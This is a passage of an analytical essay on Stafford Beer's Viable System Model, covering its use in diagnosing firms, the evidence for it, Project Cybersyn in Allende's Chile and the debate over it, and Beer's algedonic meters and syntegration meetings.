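The VSM relies heavily on models, which is awkward for a reading of Beer that sets performance against representation. Pickering calls the models a concession that Beer made after the biological computers failed. Pickering's defence is again that people revise models as they use them, here by comparing each projection with what happened. In *Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics*, Pickering (2008) says the cyberneticians took the same view of the brain's representations.

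Pickering then adds a caveat that considerably weakens this defence. Beer's models were sets of equations linking variables such as demand, revenue, share prices and technological change. In the regular running of the system, managers could revise the parameters, which set how strongly one variable affects another, but not the form of the equations. Suppose one equation makes D's sales depend on the price of bolts and the amount of building work. After some bad forecasts, the managers can give price more weight, but they cannot add a term for a new glue that is replacing bolts, although the glue is the kind of surprise that is supposed to make an economy unknowable. Somebody in System 4 may well notice the glue and rewrite the model, but then a person has done the adapting, not the updating procedure.

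The statistical filters have a similar limit. Pickering points out that they were there to "junk" almost all the information that reached them, which makes sense if a company can't use most of its records. But what they discard depends on how each reading compares with earlier ones, and they cover only what somebody has already decided to measure.

Pickering also says that the VSM, unlike the homeostat, sets no goal except adaptation. This is true of the diagram, which would suit a hospital as well as a bolt factory, but it can't be true of a company that uses the diagram. Somebody has to decide that D should make bolts before anyone can call 60,000 a poor day's output. Beer required subsidiaries to work within the intentions of the whole organisation, which System 5 sends down to them. The VSM has a measure of a firm's health, which the pond lacked, because people choose one.

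### Diagnosing firms

Beer claimed that all viable organisations already work as the VSM describes, whatever their organisation charts show, so he did not expect firms to rebuild themselves from his diagram. He thought the charts mainly helped people decide whom to blame. A consultant could use the VSM to look for functions that were missing, weak or in the wrong place. According to Beer, many organisations had no System 2, and in most firms System 4 was "a fiasco" because the people who did its work were scattered across departments. Operations research groups often ended up inside one subsidiary and served it at the expense of the rest.

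He said an experienced practitioner could often identify the main problems within a day or two, and the managers would recognise them because they had already half known about them. Fixing them could take years. Beer guessed that organisations could face no more than a quarter of the reshaping they needed.

The most persuasive example is about computers. Beer was enthusiastic about them, and in 1956 he had a Ferranti Pegasus installed at United Steel, one of the first computers in the world dedicated to management science. He wanted firms to begin by asking what kind of enterprise to be now that computers existed. In many factories, the foremen of related departments kept each other informed over tea or by telephone, and Beer had collected scores of cases. No organisation chart showed these links, so nobody automated them. A firm that brought in computers might also forbid the foremen to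 leave their own departments, or abolish their jobs. As Beer remarked, computers do not learn to shout to each other across the void as people do. The firm would look more modern but lose a channel it depended on. The VSM is useful here as a checklist, because a consultant looking for links between departments will ask about informal ones too.

*The Cybernetic Brain* quotes a 1989 list of Beer's consultancies, with clients ranging from a bakery to banks, railways, health services and national governments. Beer wrote that not all of these were major undertakings and that he did not claim "success" for massive change. He also pointed out that the clients had paid him, which shows that they expected something useful but not that they got it.

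### Does the model improve organisations?

Much of the later evidence comes from people who teach the model or sell advice based on it. *Five experiences with the viable system model* draws on more than 100 consulting and training projects at the Malik Management Zentrum in St Gallen. Its author, who worked on them, calls for more research on applications. Schwaninger (2006), in *Design for viable organizations*, examined a number of cases and concluded that they support the model's claim and show its "enormous diagnostic power". Cases like these can show that consultants and managers found the model helpful, but not how the same firms would have done with a different consultant or none. Consultants also have little reason to write up their failures.

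Schwaninger and Scheef (2016), in *A Test of the Viable System Model*, set out to go beyond case studies and test the theory empirically. *Governance for intelligent organizations* (2018) reported that a large-sample study supported the model, as the case studies had. A large sample makes it harder to select only successes. But if firms with all five systems do better, their success could be the reason they have those systems, since a prosperous firm can afford a planning department. To find out whether adopting the VSM helps, researchers would need to compare similar organisations that did and did not adopt it over time, ideally choosing at random which ones adopted it first.

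*A Systematic Review of the Viable System Model* (Fathi, Birami and Payvar, 2025) brings together the existing research on the model's applications. A long record of applications is good evidence that people in many fields find the model usable, but the case that it works better than other ways of reorganising a company is much weaker.

The VSM is also hard to refute. It is supposed to state the necessary and sufficient conditions for any organisation to be viable, a claim that Schwaninger and Scheef call bold. But Beer let a department play several roles or share a role with other departments, and he accepted a chat over tea as a link. This freedom lets a consultant find all five systems in almost any organisation that has survived, and explain any collapse afterwards by saying that one of them was too weak.

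Beer had a partial answer to this, because he thought viability came in degrees. "The amoeba succeeded, the dinosaur failed, the coelacanth muddles along," he wrote. On this view, firms with a weak System 4 should on average cope worse with change. Researchers can check whether they do, provided they score the five systems before looking at how the firms fared. One can also defend the VSM purely as a diagnostic tool. Beer complained that organisations had no language for discussing their own viability, and a language can be useful even if no evidence could refute it.

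Neither defence shows that the five systems are sufficient for survival. If the world can always surprise a company, no internal arrangement can guarantee that it survives, and a war or a rival's invention could destroy a firm with five excellent systems. Beer's own view of the economy therefore supports only the weaker claim that the VSM improves a firm's chances.

The systems theorist M. C. Jackson objected to the model for a different reason. He called it "unitary" and "functionalist", meaning roughly that it assumes an organisation's members share a purpose and analyses them by what they contribute to the whole. He thought it therefore could not deal with individual, social and political issues. Espinosa (2025), in *Revisiting the Viable System Model as an emancipatory systems approach*, replies that Jackson has become more supportive over the decades, and defends the model as a means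 of emancipation. Better data on survival would not settle this disagreement, because an organisation can survive for a long time while treating its members badly.

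## Project Cybersyn and the dispute over control, from 1971

Beer's largest attempt to apply the VSM began with a letter from Fernando Flores in Chile, dated 13 July 1971. Flores was a 28-year-old engineer and the third most senior official at CORFO, the state development agency that was nationalising industry for Salvador Allende's new socialist government. As a student, he had worked for the team that Beer's firm SIGMA sent to Chile in the 1960s. He asked Beer for advice on managing the nationalised firms, and Beer replied that he would give up any of his retainer contracts for the chance to help.

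The government needed the help. By the end of 1971 it had taken over the major mining companies and 68 other firms. Workers had seized some factories against Allende's wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in his first year had been on the government's list. The coalition parties divided the management posts equally, regardless of each party's talent, and workers in some firms ignored managers from rival parties.

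Beer arrived on 4 November and explained the VSM to Allende eight days later. When he reached System 5, which he had meant to stand for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, el pueblo" (the people). Beer wanted a first version running by March 1972, because he expected Chile's foreign reserves to run out within a year.

Pickering's history of the project relies mainly on the chapters that Beer added to *Brain of the Firm* in 1981. The historian Eden Medina also used Beer's papers and interviewed many of the Chileans involved. In *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), Medina credits Beer's team with real achievements, but fewer than Beer claimed.

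### The four parts

| Part | Purpose | What worked | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Link firms to Santiago by telex | The government used it regularly until the coup | Firms could send figures only once a day, and the team had to keep reminding managers to do it |
| Cyberstride | Filter production figures and raise alerts | A temporary version ran in March 1972, a permanent one from November | Alerts did not follow the route Beer had planned |
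| CHECO | Simulate the economy years ahead | Trial versions ran by June and September 1972 | It never got past the experimental stage |
| Operations room | Let officials see the figures and test policies | The team finished a prototype around the end of 1972 | It never went into operation |

Cybernet got started quickly because the national telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage that an earlier government had bought but never installed. The team sometimes offered factory managers a free machine to win them over.

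For Cyberstride, engineers visited each plant, drew a flow chart of its work and chose what to measure. Beer recalled ten or a dozen measures per plant, but Medina puts the number at about five. One was absenteeism, used as a sign of morale. The programs used Bayesian forecasting, which revises the odds of several explanations as new figures arrive. If a plant that normally makes 100 tons a day makes 85, the drop may be a blip, a lasting fall or the start of a decline. A figure of 99 the next day makes a blip more likely, another 85 a lasting fall, and 75 a decline. The programs ran on a single mainframe. The system was supposed to work in real time, and the team had to change machines when delays on the first one passed 48 hours.

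As in the VSM, each factory's manager was supposed to have a fixed time to deal with an alert before it went to a higher level. Beer called the choice of this period "designing freedom", since a longer one gives the factory more independence. But Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, remembered that his office ran the figures every afternoon and sent the results to CORFO without telling the factory managers. If he was right, the factories in practice lacked the main protection for their autonomy.

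Beer wanted Cyberstride to update CHECO every day and the model to then rerun a ten-year projection. He later called this "a dream unfulfilled". The model did badly when the team tested it on national statistics, and they blamed the age of the figures. The model may also have been wrong, but they had no good way to tell without fresher data.

The operations room had seven chairs in a circle, facing screens that showed slides prepared in advance. Large buttons replaced keyboards, because Beer assumed that the men in the chairs could not type and wanted to remove "the girl between themselves and the machinery". He also thought the buttons would make the room suitable for workers' committees. In his interview with The Santiago Boys, Pickering stresses the procedure, in which people in the room would make proposals and the levels below would send back objections and suggestions. He says nothing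 about the room's appearance was inherently cybernetic. The room never went into operation, so nobody found out whether officials would have followed the procedure.

### How much of Chile was in the system?

Beer wrote that by November 1972 the system covered about 400 enterprises and some 70% of the "socio-industrial economy". *The Cybernetic Brain* repeats these figures in its main text. Medina gives a much lower figure, taken from Allende's message to Congress. By May 1973 the system included 26.7% of the nationalised industries, though only "to some degree", and these industries earned half of the sector's revenue.

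That 26.7% came to more than 100 firms. If the number was just over 100, the sector had about 100 / 0.267 ≈ 375 firms, and Beer's 400 would be roughly all of them. He may have been counting every firm that the telex network could reach, while the message to Congress covered firms that engineers had begun to model. The two percentages also measure different things. The lower figure is still the safer guide to how far the project got, because Allende had no reason to understate its progress.

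The team did not build much of the VSM's structure either. Pickering said in 2022 that, as far as he knew, recursion was never fully implemented in Chile. Medina confirms that the planned management systems inside plants, enterprises and industrial sectors "never came to fruition". Cybersyn was therefore mostly a reporting system for CORFO.

Cybersyn also covered only part of the problem. The team measured production while inflation, hoarding, the black market and an American credit squeeze were wrecking the economy. Pickering says Cybersyn was designed for a world that could always surprise its managers, yet most of the surprises were in things nobody had arranged to measure. Beer admitted afterwards that his model could not adequately represent the changes that took place under Allende.

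### The October strike

In October 1972 the owners of Chile's trucks stopped work to bring down the government, and shopkeepers and professional associations joined them. Flores set up an emergency centre around the telex network, which carried about 2,000 messages a day. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, officials learned from the messages which roads were open, where their trucks were and which places were short of fuel or raw materials. A CORFO official credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 drivers. The government survived, and Allende soon made Flores minister of the economy. Afterwards CORFO used the network to send the president a daily report with figures only a few days old, whereas earlier statistics had taken six months.

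Cybersyn's clearest success came from people using telex machines to tell others where to send trucks, which required none of the project's more ambitious parts. Beer was delighted with the result, but Pickering concedes that the government was using the network for surveillance and direct command, with no mutual adjustment between levels.

The strike convinced Flores that technology could do little about inflation or the threat of a coup, whereas Beer responded by planning to extend cybernetics to distribution, consumption and government. Beer also wanted workers to build the models of their own factories. In practice, engineers were told to consult workers' committees but often talked down to the workers or dealt only with managers, and most workers never heard of Cybersyn. At MADEMSA, an electrical appliance maker, employees did use the production measures as a basis for bonuses, but the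 firm dropped the project when the manager who supported it left. In April 1973 Tomás Kohn, one of the engineers, wrote to Beer that people accepted the work only as a way to get "a more effective traditional management".

On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew him, and he died in the palace. Officers tried to understand Cybersyn, failed, and dismantled the room. Flores spent three years in prison.

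### Beer's idea of freedom

Beer thought that other people, as well as companies and economies, are too complex for anyone to know or control completely. He concluded that an organisation should restrict its members' variety only as much as it must to survive as an organisation. If four mills share a limited supply of cotton, for example, head office may ration the cotton but should leave each mill to arrange its own shifts.

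Pickering uses "subpolitics" to mean the arrangement of people and information within which people argue over policies. He admires Beer for working out such an arrangement in detail, whereas political theorists often conclude only that people should have more freedom.

Somebody still has to decide what survival requires. If the mills exist to produce as much cloth as possible, head office can say that night shifts are essential too. In a lecture of February 1973, Beer argued that anyone who knows a system's objectives can calculate how much liberty its members can have while it remains effective. John Adams, reviewing the lecture that year, objected that Chileans were fighting over the objectives and over who should control the country. People can use Beer's rule to work out how little control they need only if they already agree on the aim.

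### Four charges and their replies

The press attack began the day after Beer made the project public in a lecture, when Joseph Hanlon wrote in *New Scientist* that Beer "believes people must be managed from the top down" and had made "a tool that vastly increases the power at the top". He added that many people would think Beer "the supertechnocrat of them all". Beer called the article a "hysterical verbal onslaught". In 1981 Werner Ulrich published a longer, philosophical critique. Pickering's 2004 article gives this dispute far less attention than his book *The Cybernetic Brain*, which sorts the criticism into four charges.

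The first objection is that Cybersyn was rule by experts. Specialists invented the viable system model and gave specialists key positions in it, and nobody asked Chilean workers whether they wanted it. Pickering largely accepts this. He adds that Beer never seems to have expected the model's basic form to change once it was in place, which is odd in a theory of adaptation. Pickering defends Beer on the grounds that expert solutions aren't always bad and that Beer was an expert in a subject few people understood. That is a reason to listen to Beer's advice, but it doesn't justify giving workers no say in whether to take it.

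Critics also feared that alerts would become surveillance. Beer described an alert as a cry for help and assumed that senior managers would respond by helping. A less friendly management could use the same alerts to choose which plants to close. Beer's comparison with the body fails here, because companies do close factories, while a brain does not discard a leg that has pins and needles. Ulrich objected in particular to sending alerts up automatically, because experienced managers might otherwise learn which ones to hold back to protect the people below them. Pickering has no real answer to this charge. He also reports that in July 1973 members of the opposition sent Beer messages saying that Allende's successor would keep Cybersyn, without the "nonsense" about worker participation.

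Pickering resists the third charge, top-down command, more than the others. Ulrich wrote that Cybersyn's hierarchy and its idea of autonomy "one-sidedly serve the top decision maker, the government". Pickering answers that the critics missed the VSM's most cybernetic feature, the two-way links that let its levels veto each other's proposals. He is right that this differs from a chain of command. But he concedes that those in charge could easily replace the links with one-way orders, as the government did during the strike.

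This concession matters more than Pickering allows, because a manager's veto differs from a homeostat's. A homeostat's relay trips when its current goes out of range, whatever the other units are doing. A factory manager who rejects a plan from above has only as much power as the people above are willing to respect, and in Beer's model System 3 can overrule a subsidiary. The two-way links work like homeostats only if the lower level has some independent power to refuse, such as a legal right, a union or control of something the centre needs. The truck owners had that kind of power in October 1972, and the government used the network to defeat them. The elected government may well have been right to do so, since it faced people who wanted a coup, but the episode supports the critics' view that the network increased the power of the centre.

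Ulrich's main complaint was about goals. He distinguished a "purposive" system, which serves ends that someone else has chosen, from a "purposeful" one, which can deliberate about its own. He thought the VSM was purposive, so its goals would have to come from the top. He granted that Chile's government wanted democratic socialism, but thought Cybersyn only helped workers to be better tools of production, which he considered closer to "managerial fascism".

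Pickering replies that Allende's government was elected and that the links between levels ran both ways. He admits that the first point is about Chile, not the VSM, and that Beer does not seem to have expected new goals to come from below.

Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, offers a different defence. He argues that a person's freedom depends on the obstacles they face, the range of choices available and who sets the limits of that range. The coalition estimated in its programme that half of Chile's children under fifteen were malnourished. Higher production could have given their families many more choices, and Thomas thinks Ulrich gave this too little weight. This is a good answer to the phrase about fascism, but Ulrich's charge concerns who sets the limits. On that question, Thomas says only that the VSM is value-free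 and not responsible for how people use it. Ulrich could have agreed, since the goals of a value-free model must come from elsewhere.

### The algedonic meters

Pickering's other answer to Ulrich is a device that Beer proposed in March 1972. The government could speak to the public at length on television, but viewers had no way to reply. Beer wanted to give a sample of homes a dial that people could turn towards "happy" or "unhappy" while they watched. The studio would add up the readings and show the total on the screen, so that the politician and the audience could respond to each other.

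Beer preferred the meters to opinion polls because a poll covers only what pollsters think to ask. With the meters, a politician might float a wild idea and discover a wish nobody had known about. Pickering thinks a society could use them to keep finding out what its goals are, and that Ulrich was therefore wrong about the VSM, at least in principle.

Beer's son Simon built ten linked meters, and Beer's group tried them in Chile with fifteen friends. The friends soon learned to rig the system, for instance by agreeing to alternate between approval and disapproval to confuse the lecturer. Beer decided that the design needed more research, and the meters were never introduced in Chile.

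The total can mislead even without rigging. If five viewers set their dials to +8 and five to −8, the total is zero, the same as when all ten are bored, so a politician could not tell a bitterly divided country from an indifferent one. Viewers can also react only to what the studio broadcasts. They can reject a goal proposed by somebody in power, but they can't propose one themselves, which was Ulrich's complaint about the VSM.

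### Syntegration

Beer came closer to an answer with syntegration, a way of running meetings that he had been developing since the 1950s and tested in five large experiments in 1990. It brings together thirty people who share an interest in a broad question. There is no agenda, because Beer thought an agenda kept new ideas out. Each person writes down at least one statement that seems important. The participants then walk around, discuss and improve the statements, and vote for the best twelve, which become the topics.

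Beer organised the discussions around the icosahedron, a solid with twelve corners and thirty edges. Each corner stands for a topic with its own discussion group, and each edge stands for a person, who belongs to the groups at both ends. Five edges meet at every corner, so the thirty people form twelve groups of five. The groups take turns meeting, and each meets at least three times.

Because everyone belongs to two groups, an idea raised in one group can pass directly to the five neighbouring groups, from them to five more, and then to the last one on the far side (1 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 12). Beer called this reverberation, and he hoped that an idea would change along the way until it belonged to all the participants rather than to the person who first had it.

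The opening statements at a 1990 syntegration in Toronto on the question "What Kind of Future do You Want?" included "God is a verb not a noun". The final statements included a call to move decisions to the local level. Beer did not claim they contained major discoveries and said the process mattered more than the product.

Pickering finds it hard to imagine anyone turning a syntegration into a system of command, because no position in the icosahedron outranks another. He notes that participants can speak only on their assigned topics, apart from a limited role as critics of other groups, but they are free to leave when the event ends. The organisers still have some influence, because somebody has to choose the broad question and publicise the event, and trained facilitators run it. But the thirty participants choose the topics themselves, which neither the VSM nor the meters allowed.

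This equality depends on the group being small. Each person takes full part in two of the twelve discussions. A country of millions would need many separate meetings and some way of combining their results, and whoever combined them would have the kind of privileged position that the icosahedron removes. A syntegration also ends in statements, which the participants cannot carry out unless they already run the organisation. This is partly why it is hard to turn into a system of command. If thirty Chilean workers had used one to agree on new goals for their industry, they would still have had to persuade CORFO to adopt them.
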